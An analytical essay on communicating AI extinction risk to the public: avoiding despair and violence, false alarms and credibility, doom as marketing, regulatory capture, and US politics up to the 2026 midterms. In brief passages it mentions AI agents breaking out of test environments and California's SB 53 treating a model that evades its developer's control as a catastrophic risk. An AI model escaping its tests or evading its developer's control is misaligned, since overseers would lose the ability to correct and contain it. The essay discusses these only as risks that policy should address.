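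Some warnings are still more dangerous than others. "AI may kill us, and voters can help to stop it" gives an angry reader something lawful to do. "These men will certainly kill your children, and no government will stop them" suggests that nothing lawful can work. Even apart from the wrong of killing, people who fear extinction have good reason to oppose violence. The companies would replace a murdered executive, and the public would probably associate the whole cause with the murderer. Moreno-Gama seems to have understood in January that executives would be replaced. Yudkowsky and PauseAI both condemned the attack, but a condemnation published afterwards comes too late for that attacker, so the warning itself needs to include one.

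### How to tell people

A speaker who wants to avoid both despair and violence should start by giving her honest estimate of the chance of extinction, how far other experts disagree, and whether she assumes that companies will carry on as they are. If her estimate is 15 per cent, the risk is appalling, but an 85 per cent chance of survival remains, so people have reason both to act and to keep planning for old age. A speaker who thinks death is nearly certain can't offer that comfort, though she can admit that she may be wrong.

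She should be equally honest about the remedy. Suppose she thinks a treaty would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 5, and that a campaign has a one in ten chance of getting governments to adopt it. The campaign would then reduce the risk by 1.5 percentage points. This isn't a clear path to victory, but it is far from hopeless, and saying so is more truthful than telling people that they can save the world or that nothing they do matters.

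People also need a request they can carry out. Research on emergency warnings supports this. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) advises officials to tell people clearly what the danger is and what to do, and to expect them to check the warning with others before acting. For AI, the request might be to ask a member of Congress to support independent safety tests, or to attend a local meeting with a friend so that nobody has to face the subject alone. Evan Hubinger's admission in September that Anthropic had no plan was admirably frank, but it did not tell the public what they could do.

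Preparing people for the shock mostly requires ordinary consideration. A lecturer can say what the talk is about so that anyone who would rather not hear it can leave. A parent can wait until a child asks. A campaign group can decide in advance how its moderators will respond to talk of suicide or violence, and whom they will call. People may also cope better with a frightening AI incident if they already know how such incidents can happen and what they can ask politicians to do about them.

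Nikola Jurkovic's Thanksgiving letter paired a clear forecast with requests that his readers could carry out. Even his advice to store food, which would not protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence, would help in a cyberattack or power cut, and any household can follow it in an afternoon.

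## False alarms and credibility

Nikola Jurkovic's family will be able to check his forecast, and if people are still in charge of the world in 2031, his relatives may take his next warning less seriously. The same can happen to a whole field. People who warn the public early may lose trust that they will need later, when the danger is closer and they have something specific to ask for.

In 2023, a contributor to a forum for effective altruists worried that warnings about AI extinction risk had succeeded too soon. The writer thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30, so the public would spend years hearing about extinction while seeing AI's benefits and the ordinary harms that other critics had predicted. By 2028 the excitement of 2023 might look silly and embarrass the politicians who had taken it seriously, and leaders would still remember that embarrassment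 when the most dangerous period began.

The writer did not think it had been wrong to speak, since early support might be needed. The writer advised saying plainly that nobody knows when the danger will arrive, and not antagonising researchers who study present harms, because they might look like the ones who had been right. Some readers doubted that a backlash would come, because they expected AI to keep doing impressive things and so the worry would never seem absurd. Another reader replied that people who use AI every day and see no disaster would conclude that it was safe.

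A small backlash came in August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said events had effectively disproved the idea that human-level AI was imminent. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, most of whom had moved their forecasts slightly later. Stuart Russell said that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence". According to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had pointed out that a "short" forecast used to mean decades, while by 2025 even ten years could count as long.

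By the following summer, more Americans than before named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction, so the officials' verdict evidently did not stop the public from listening. But the verdict does show that a politician who dislikes a warning can declare it false long before the predicted date.

### What ten quiet years would cost

How much trust a warner loses depends on how confident he was. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

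A listener hears a man warn that AI may cause a catastrophe within ten years. She gives even odds that he is reliable or merely alarmist. If he is reliable, the chance of catastrophe is the one he states, p. If he is merely alarmist, she expects a quiet decade for certain. Ten years pass and nothing happens. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, her credence that he is reliable is now:

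0.5(1 − p) / [0.5(1 − p) + 0.5] = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

| Chance of catastrophe he gave | Chance of a quiet decade if he is reliable | Her credence that he is reliable, afterwards |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 90% | 47% |
| 30% | 70% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |

The man who said 10 per cent loses almost no credibility after a quiet decade, because he had told her that one was likely. If he repeated the warning through three quiet decades, her confidence in him would still be 42 per cent. The man who said 90 per cent loses nearly all his credibility after one. Short deadlines also damage credibility. If someone gives even odds of disaster within a year, and repeats the forecast every year, confidence in him falls to 3 per cent after five quiet years.

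This assumes that the listener remembers the forecast. If she heard "10 per cent" as "it will happen", she will judge the forecaster as if he had said something like 90, and her trust in him may end up at 9 per cent instead of 47. Such mishearing seems fairly common. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) compared forecasters who used numbers with forecasters who used words such as "unlikely". Those who used numbers kept more credibility when an event they had called improbable happened, but those who used words kept more when it did not. This suggests that if a decade passes without catastrophe, someone who put extinction at 10 per cent may have less credibility than someone who called it unlikely.

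A likely explanation, from Jenkins (2018), is that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, while people tend to read a number as pointing towards its happening. But people mostly associate "unlikely" with things that never happen at all, according to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. A speaker can reduce both problems by giving both probabilities, for example about a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone within a decade and a nine in ten chance that it doesn't.

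Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Because the claim is conditional, ten years without superintelligence would be no evidence against it. But Yudkowsky has also repeatedly refused to predict a date, and a listener may distrust someone who never says when he could be proved wrong.

A weather forecaster who loses trust by wrongly predicting rain can regain it when it does rain, but someone who warns of human extinction can't regain trust by being right about it, because nobody would be alive to give them credit. They can earn trust only through smaller predictions that come true first, such as that AI agents will break out of their test environments.

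### Do people stop listening?

Forecasters in other fields have long had to worry about false alarms. In Carnation, a small town in Washington state, an evacuation alarm went off several times when there was no emergency. Each time, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site to wait for residents, but "nobody's coming up", he told Nautilus for its article *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. One resident said if the alarm sounded again, she would wait to find out whether it was real.

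*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment on false alarms. On each of a series of imaginary nights, participants read a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, then decided whether to salt a town's roads. Some groups received more false alarms than others. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part, and that false alarms made them moderately less willing to follow the advice. However, people made worse decisions when false alarms were very rare, and slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of frost improved both their compliance and their decisions.

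False alarms therefore have a real but limited effect, at least over many small decisions about ice. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) uses a mathematical model to show how a forecaster who expects false alarms to reduce compliance can account for this when choosing how probable an event must be before he issues a warning. For AI, a higher threshold would preserve some trust, but it would delay the warning and might make it too late to act on.

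Silence can also damage trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) contrasts a volcanic evacuation in the 1970s, which people later considered justified although no eruption followed, with several eruptions that officials failed to warn about, including the one at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia. The failures to warn brought lasting criticism. If people survive a disaster caused by AI, they will ask who knew about the danger, and experts who kept quiet to protect their credibility may lose it.

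The same paper reports that people stop complying soonest when they take each alert as a yes-or-no prediction. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire services do with their danger ratings. An AI researcher could do the same by publishing a risk estimate every year and explaining why it has gone up or down.

### False alarm or disaster averted?

People who think AI warnings are overblown often compare them to the year 2000 computer bug. Old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900 and that banks, power stations and hospitals would fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong when the date arrived, and many people decided the experts had panicked over nothing.

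Programmers had been working on the Y2K bug for more than a decade, which may be why so little went wrong. Some faults still got through. In northern England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. But countries such as Italy prepared much less and also had few serious failures. They may have benefited from software that others had repaired, or the danger may have been smaller than the experts believed. It is hard to say how much of the alarm was justified, because we can't observe what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything.

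The year 2000 fault had a known fix, so officials could announce before the date that the danger was shrinking. Someone who warns of a danger with no known remedy can't give an all-clear, and if nothing happens, she can't point to a repair that prevented it. Avoiding these problems is an advantage of waiting for a plan. Jurkovic would face a similar problem if governments did slow development, because critics in 2031 might remember the date in his forecast but forget that it applied only if governments didn't slow down.

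In 1976 the United States government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. It stopped after some of them developed a paralysing illness, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. The 2023 forum post warned of a similar outcome for politicians. But most of the damage came from the hurried vaccination rather than the warning, which is a reason to be careful about what one asks governments to do.

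Other supposed precedents fit AI badly. A second forum writer looked for credible predictions that trains or electricity would end the world and found only smaller fears, such as the fear that jolting railway carriages would drive passengers mad. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, in case it made a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that the collider was safe, but AI experts have no similar consensus that AI is safe.

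The same writer asked people on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed. Nobody supplied one that met the writer's admittedly high standard, but fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers were already sympathetic. People did point to campaigners who had demanded strict rules for models that turned out to be harmless. The public may not distinguish such calls for precaution from predictions of disaster. The writer thought it would be fair to accuse the field of crying wolf if no AI capable of overpowering humanity appeared within ten years.

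Ioan Marc Jones, a writer for a British group that campaigns against harms from AI, thinks the charge of crying wolf is already fair. His *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) lists warnings about AI alongside Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years, and says none of it has happened. One of his examples is the 2023 statement on extinction, which gave no date and so could not have failed by 2026. His argument about the public is stronger. He believes AI might really help to build bioweapons or attack power grids, and he thinks constant hyperbole has left people unable to tell which dangers are serious.

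### Doom as advertising

Listeners also ask what someone who warns them stands to gain. Lee Vinsel, of Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Applied to AI, the charge is that a company advertises its product's power when it says the product might kill everyone. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, wrote that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering enormous share sales when Jacob Coxon's resignation made the news.

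Most of these critics do not accuse anyone of lying. Serazio thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger mean what they say. He adds that the danger gives companies a reason to keep building, because they can argue that less scrupulous people would otherwise get there first. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that journalists assume the technology's makers know best, and so let the industry decide what the argument is about. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) complains that the warnings are so mixed with marketing that readers can hardly judge the size of the threat.

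Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to sell give the same warning. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

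This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear to raise money. It does not rebut Serazio's argument, because a sincere warning can still attract investors. A company's willingness to slow down does not settle the matter either. Anthropic gives something up by postponing its next model, which an advertiser would normally avoid, but calling a model "too powerful to train yet" also makes it sound impressive.

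A speaker's motive affects how much evidence a warning provides, but not whether the danger is real. An executive's warning about extinction is hardly evidence of anything if he would give it whether or not he believed it. An engineer who gives up a fortune to say the same thing almost certainly believes it, though she may still be wrong. Some Americans already attribute such talk from AI leaders to marketing, so campaigners have good reason to rely on speakers who do not own shares in the companies.

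### Warnings and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. A large AI company can afford licences, audits and lawyers that would ruin a small competitor, so it might exaggerate a danger to get expensive rules passed. CMSWire's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* made this charge after the heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement. It allowed that they might not be consciously trying to block competition, but doubted that they would mind if that were the result.

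The suspicion has spread across the political spectrum. Jones raised it as a campaigner for stricter rules. On the American right, Dragu (2026) asked in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* whether the warnings were an excuse for global control. Gary Marcus makes a related complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, that the alarm has made AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be and drowned out calmer predictions. Marcus wants much more work on AI safety himself, so he cannot be objecting to concern as such.

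AI companies have also lobbied against rules, including California's SB 1047, which suggests they don't welcome every kind of regulation. A company might still oppose one bill and hope to profit from another, so a better test is who would bear the cost of each rule. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and start-ups rarely spend that much. A freeze at today's level of ability might suit whichever company is ahead. But the treaty MIRI wants would stop the leading companies from building the AI they are racing towards, so it would be a poor way to protect them.

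### Admitting that nobody has a solution

In May 2023, shortly after he left Google, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that he wished he had "a nice simple solution" but was not sure one existed (Fortune, 2023). Some listeners will have admired his honesty, but others may have wondered why they should listen to an expert who doesn't know what to do.

In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies and found that admitting uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the speaker. Twenty-three of the studies individually found no effect. Admitting doubt therefore seems fairly safe on average, though it doesn't generally win trust.

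Admitting uncertainty may also help preserve trust if the speaker turns out to be wrong. In *When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024), 800 people read a statement from a fictional health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine did not cause inflammation of the heart. The authority sounded certain in some versions and admitted uncertainty in others. Participants then read new evidence that the statement was wrong. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that the authority lost less trust if it had admitted its uncertainty at the start. A British experiment, also about a vaccine, had a similar result. Both experiments tested false reassurances rather than false alarms, but they support the advice to say openly that the timing is unknown.

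The way a speaker admits doubt matters as well:

- In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people found information less trustworthy when it came with a vague remark that uncertainty existed than when it came with a range of numbers. The vague remark damaged trust in the source in only one of the two studies.
- Howe, MacInns and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, found that a best and a worst case, such as a sea-level rise of one to four feet, increased confidence in the scientists. Trust fell when the scientists added that storms could make the effects worse in ways they could not fully predict.
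- According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, people tend to see confident speakers as experts until they can check the results. A speaker also looks less credible if she gives a single precise number for something that nobody can calculate.

These findings support giving a range rather than a single figure such as Hubinger's 10 per cent, and Jones mocks the round numbers in AI forecasts for much the same reason. The findings are less helpful to someone who thinks even her range may be badly wrong. If she says so, people may trust her a little less, as happened with the climate scientists, but leaving it out would mislead them.

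The effect of admitting uncertainty probably also depends on what people already believe. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected that people who already accept the evidence would lose trust in a speaker who admits doubt about it. If that holds for AI, a hedged warning will reduce trust most among people who are already worried, the people a campaign relies on.

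All these experiments concern admissions of doubt about facts. Admitting that you have no solution is different, and people's reaction to it probably depends on the speaker's job. Patients don't usually think a doctor is incompetent because she can't cure an incurable cancer. An engineer gets less sympathy if he says he doesn't know how to keep a bridge standing while his firm continues to build it. Hinton had already left an AI company when he said he had no solution, but Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he admitted that it had no plan, so a listener could reasonably trust him more and the company less.

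## Effects on policy and politics

Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger could both admit that they had no solution because they hoped somebody else would act. Many people who want to warn the public hope a government will act. They imagine that people will come to believe in the danger, care enough to vote on it, press their representatives for something specific, and get a law that officials enforce. People who prefer to brief politicians in private hope to skip most of these steps.

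### Where the chain can break

Convincing people of the danger has been easier than making it a political priority. By the autumn of 2026 about a third of Americans took the danger of extinction very seriously, but in June only 6 per cent of voters had named AI as one of their top two issues. AI seemed to matter much more by the midterm elections in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's guide, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters could call AI a major factor and still care more about the cost of living. They could also have been thinking of how data centres affect their electricity bills, without having heard of superintelligence.

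People can pressure politicians most easily when they know what to ask for and who can grant it. Voters passed more than 40 local ballot measures to restrict data centres that November, because a town can block construction within its borders. A company could still train superintelligence in another state or country, so people who fear extinction have to go through Congress. If they write to a senator without making a specific request, the senator can satisfy them by promising to look into the matter.

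Congress can then fail to pass anything. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support one even if every Democrat did. If President Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a federal law far more easily than its supporters can pass it.

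A bill can also stall for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a single committee on AI in November because he thought Congress had made too little progress. Ted Cruz, who then chaired the committee that handles much of the subject, said that taking AI away from existing committees made no sense, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Some House Democrats who were about to become committee chairs lobbied against a similar plan because they wanted to protect their own jurisdiction.

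Even a strong law may be hard to enforce. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also ban systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. An inspector would have to decide how many tasks make a broad range, and might have to find an ability that the company had missed. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* similarly points out that computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, and that regulators would have to say when improvement across many tasks becomes unacceptable.

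If each of the five steps has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the whole chain succeeds only about 17 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent figure is invented, and one event can complete several steps at once. A serious accident, for example, might lead people to believe in the danger, care about it and ring their senator in the same week. But the calculation shows why a campaign can change public opinion and still achieve little.

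### Officials or voters?

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a forum essay, argues for concentrating on officials and experts. Lobbying a few hundred people is quicker than changing public opinion, which matters if superintelligence is near. An honest and informed conversation is also easier with a small group than with millions of people who pick up slogans and rumours. The essay points out that governments already deal with some dangers voters rarely think about, such as asteroids and biological weapons. Officials may act without public pressure because they want to avoid a later scandal or protect national power.

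Asteroids are an easy case, however, because no company has a financial reason to oppose stopping them. In 2023 a campaigner for a worldwide pause argued that politicians need public support to stand up to the AI industry's lobbyists, and that without it they have to settle for whatever the companies will accept. The campaigner also thought that public anger could make companies more willing to let outsiders test their models, because they would want someone independent to vouch for them.

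The campaigner thought a movement could say what a law should achieve and leave the drafting to legislators and specialists. This partly answers Freitas-Groff's correspondents, who said in 2017 that nobody knew what to ask for. The approach works only if the specialists have a good draft ready, because legislators who know only that voters are frightened may pass something useless. The campaigner was less worried about clumsy rules than most people would be. Federal agencies took an average of 3.4 years to assess the environmental effects of certain projects, and the campaigner thought even paperwork would be valuable if it delayed AI by a few years.

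*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* gives two examples of AI policies that seemed to owe little to voters: President Biden's 2023 executive order and the controls on exporting advanced chips. Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Few voters had asked for either policy, so Trump probably risked little by undoing them.

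The London nonprofit ControlAI has tried to persuade British politicians directly. Between late 2024 and May 2025 its staff briefed more than 70 members of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and asked them to support a public statement that acknowledges the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had done so. This is good evidence that politicians will publicly endorse the concern once somebody explains it to them in person, but weaker evidence that they will act on it. Signing carries little political risk, especially for members of the House of Lords, who never face voters. ControlAI also helps members of the public write to their representatives, so it treats briefing politicians and involving the public as compatible.

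*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, written early in Trump's second term, claims that the private approach could achieve little more. It argues that people who know a subject well seldom change their minds when they hear another argument, and that researchers and officials had already formed their views on AI. Most of the public had not, it says, because they thought of AI as a chatbot whose makers understood how it worked.

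The essay argued that small protests could backfire for the same reason. If the first attempt to persuade someone fails, the next one becomes harder, so a person who first hears about extinction from a few odd-looking people with placards may dismiss it for good. One commenter replied that small protests are the only way to get big ones. Another recalled that protests about internet freedom and a German railway station were large almost from the start, but a third pointed out that the railway protesters could build on decades of environmental campaigning. None of them had data on whether small protests help or hurt.

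The essay was too pessimistic about officials and their allies. It named Elon Musk as someone who would not change his mind, yet he endorsed a slowdown in September 2026. Soares had cited Ted Cruz as a politician worried only about falling behind China, but in November Cruz said he hoped the two parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". But he said this after frightening incidents, weeks of public warnings and a heavy election defeat for his party, so private persuasion may have contributed little.

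### Mercury, carbon and party loyalty

Politicisation lets people take sides without considering the issue. A Republican with no opinion about AI might oppose a safety bill because Democrats support it, and a Democrat might support a bad one because Republicans oppose it. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* lists two further harms. The party that opposed safety measures would stop cooperating on them, and the party that favoured them would mix them up with its other beliefs.

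Mercury regulation was more contested than one participant in the 2022 forum debate suggested when citing mercury as a problem solved out of public view. The Environmental Protection Agency completed its mercury rule for power plants in 2011 and expected it to cost about $9.6 billion a year. More than 20 states challenged the rule, and 46 senators voted to overturn it. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency should have considered the cost before deciding to regulate, but by then most plants had complied or closed. Mercury pollution from coal plants fell by more than 80 per cent between 2010 and 2017, partly because cheap gas was replacing coal.

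The mercury rule therefore succeeded despite opposition. It helped that the agency already had legal authority to act and that the plants could buy equipment that worked.

Senators of both parties objected to the cost of limiting carbon dioxide before the public split along party lines over global warming, which supports the reply that cost, rather than publicity, caused the fight. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Gallup's polls from around that time found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two fifths of Republicans.

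The ozone layer is a useful third case, because the public knew about the danger and the remedy was cheap. Americans had read since the 1970s that chemicals in spray cans were destroying ozone, and many stopped buying the cans. In 1988 the Senate still voted 83 to 0 to approve a treaty limiting the chemicals. Manufacturers opposed limits at first but came to expect they could sell substitutes.

Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a measure's chances of passing depend more on its cost than on how many people have heard of the problem. If so, a modest reporting requirement for AI might pass as easily as the ozone treaty did, while AI companies would fight a worldwide halt even if campaigners avoided publicity.

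Publicity can make a political fight over AI risk worse, because a politician can please his supporters by mocking a famous cause but gains little by attacking one nobody has heard of. The essay on mass movements predicted that this would be rare, because its writer thought that most politicians want to get things done and that polarisation comes mainly from people who profit from anger. It named Donald Trump as an exception.

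### After the alarms of 2023

Several governments acted in the months after the public warnings of 2023, but it is unclear how much the warnings influenced them. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, discussed "existential threats", among other risks, with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. The one-sentence statement on extinction appeared six days later, and on 7 June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. The statement may have encouraged him, but he had already heard the argument from the companies.

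At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an institute to test new models. That focus on catastrophic harm did not last. France hosted a later summit in February 2025, named it the AI Action Summit and emphasised investment. Britain and the United States declined to sign that summit's declaration. Britain kept its institute but replaced "Safety" in the name with "Security".

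Biden issued his executive order two days before the Bletchley summit. It made companies report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models, but it also dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David whose villain is a rogue AI. Officials, scientists, chatbots and the film could all have influenced the order, so nobody can say how much the open letters contributed.

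Congress did less. A bipartisan working group formed by Chuck Schumer recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards. According to WFTV, Republican leaders then focused on innovation and made no major push for safeguards. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," Hickenlooper said in November 2026.

State laws have lasted better. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a year after he vetoed the bill that Soares and his friend disagreed about. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise the alarm. It counts a model that evades its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe, so it addresses the kind of danger Soares fears. After his veto Newsom had asked a group of academics for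 advice, and State Senator Scott Wiener drew on their report when he wrote SB 53. This supports the view that experts can get results. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots in response to a different fear, that chatbots may encourage children to harm themselves.

### The hoax and the accord

The warnings of 2026 also coincided with other events. In July employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. In response, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and OpenAI's outside checks began in November. The essay's influence is fairly clear, but the attack on Hugging Face had also just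 happened and may have influenced the companies. They also remained free to change their minds.

Trump responded on 14 September with six social media posts. He called the fear that AI would destroy the world "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia "or the Global Warming Scam" (Anews, *I am the hoax buster*, 2026), and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and argued that he was turning a complicated debate into a familiar partisan story about hoaxes and traitors. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he apparently thought the word was a more flattering name for AI.

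A week later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary and nobody could enforce it in court, but Trump would have had little reason to hold the ceremony if he thought he could ignore the alarm.

These events look like the politicisation that cautious people had predicted. The public warnings evidently provoked the posts, but they did not create Trump's position. He had rescinded Biden's order 20 months earlier, and Basu notes that he had wanted to accelerate AI from the start. Working quietly had not kept the subject out of party politics either. Trump's adviser David Sacks had complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, so some AI safety advocates' access to the Biden administration gave the Trump administration a reason to distrust them.

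Not all Republicans had followed the president by the end of 2026. Salon's *Hoax* (2026) reported that the president's former strategist Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders planned to appear together the day after the posts to argue that humans should stay in control of AI. In November, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety. He would have had good reason not to join if AI had already become a simple test of party loyalty.

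The FRONTIER Act may show whether this cooperation can last. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in June with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. After the elections Trahan began rewriting it, and she may advance it without him. Lau and colleagues report that one change would let states keep stricter AI laws. Two politicians could disagree about this change even if they agree that AI might cause a catastrophe.

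### Would a popular movement help?

Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would stop focusing on extinction and damage the experts' credibility. In an interview with Transformer, he admitted that keeping the discussion among insiders also has a drawback, because there is a "huge epistemic gap" between the small community that follows AI closely and everyone else. But he doubted that people without the background could contribute much, and said he had no solution.

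Alex McCoy thinks the experts' reputation will never be enough to counter the industry's money and political influence, which he calls "hard power". He thinks people who worry about extinction can match it only by joining groups that have power of their own. Left-wing organisers usually centre a campaign on the people a problem hurts most, because those people will fight hardest. For AI, these might be graduates who can't find work or women whose faces appear in fake pornography. McCoy thinks their complaints arise because a few unaccountable executives are gathering enormous power, which also worries Soares.

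John Sherman agrees that most people will come to the topic of extinction by "side roads". He wants ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities, where a neighbour would be more persuasive than a stranger who uses technical terms. He also thinks the main task is to convince people that they can make a difference, rather than that superintelligence is bad. This fits Witte's theory that frightened people look away unless they feel able to act.

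The main weakness in this plan is that allies may stop campaigning once they get what they want. A village that opposes a data centre has succeeded if the company builds it in the next county, and a union may accept money for retraining. Neither then has any reason to keep campaigning until superintelligence is banned. Sherman and McCoy can reply that the same villagers will be easier to reach the second time, but there is little evidence yet on whether they will take part again.

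### What the midterms showed

The midterm elections tested whether money from the AI industry could beat a popular cause. Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit, led the spending. Leading the Future, whose donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation. Public First, which Amodei and Anthropic support, wants stricter rules. The contest was therefore partly between two groups of AI investors and executives.

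| Group | Spending | Candidates for Congress who won |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit, which gives these figures, notes that Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its better record is weak evidence of its influence. Two of its races were still undecided at the time.

The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost, and politicians elsewhere could reasonably conclude that writing an AI law might end their careers. In this way, industry money can block a law that most voters support.

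The victory also had drawbacks. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from election records that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but that contested general-election races received only 5 per cent of their direct spending. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. He attributed most of the public's anger to data centres and the threat to jobs, though one of his experts also mentioned the industry's own talk of AI killing everyone.

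Candidates who attacked the industry did well. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats in Texas and Ohio used local unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. Scott Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, who had championed his state's AI law, both won seats in the House. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, including in places where AI was not the main issue, so many of these candidates might have won anyway. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

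Extinction did come up in the campaign, usually as part of a complaint about wealth. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI might wipe out humanity. The speech is a very good example of McCoy's strategy, though Leicht could answer that a line in a speech doesn't commit Ossoff to anything.

### What Congress is responding to

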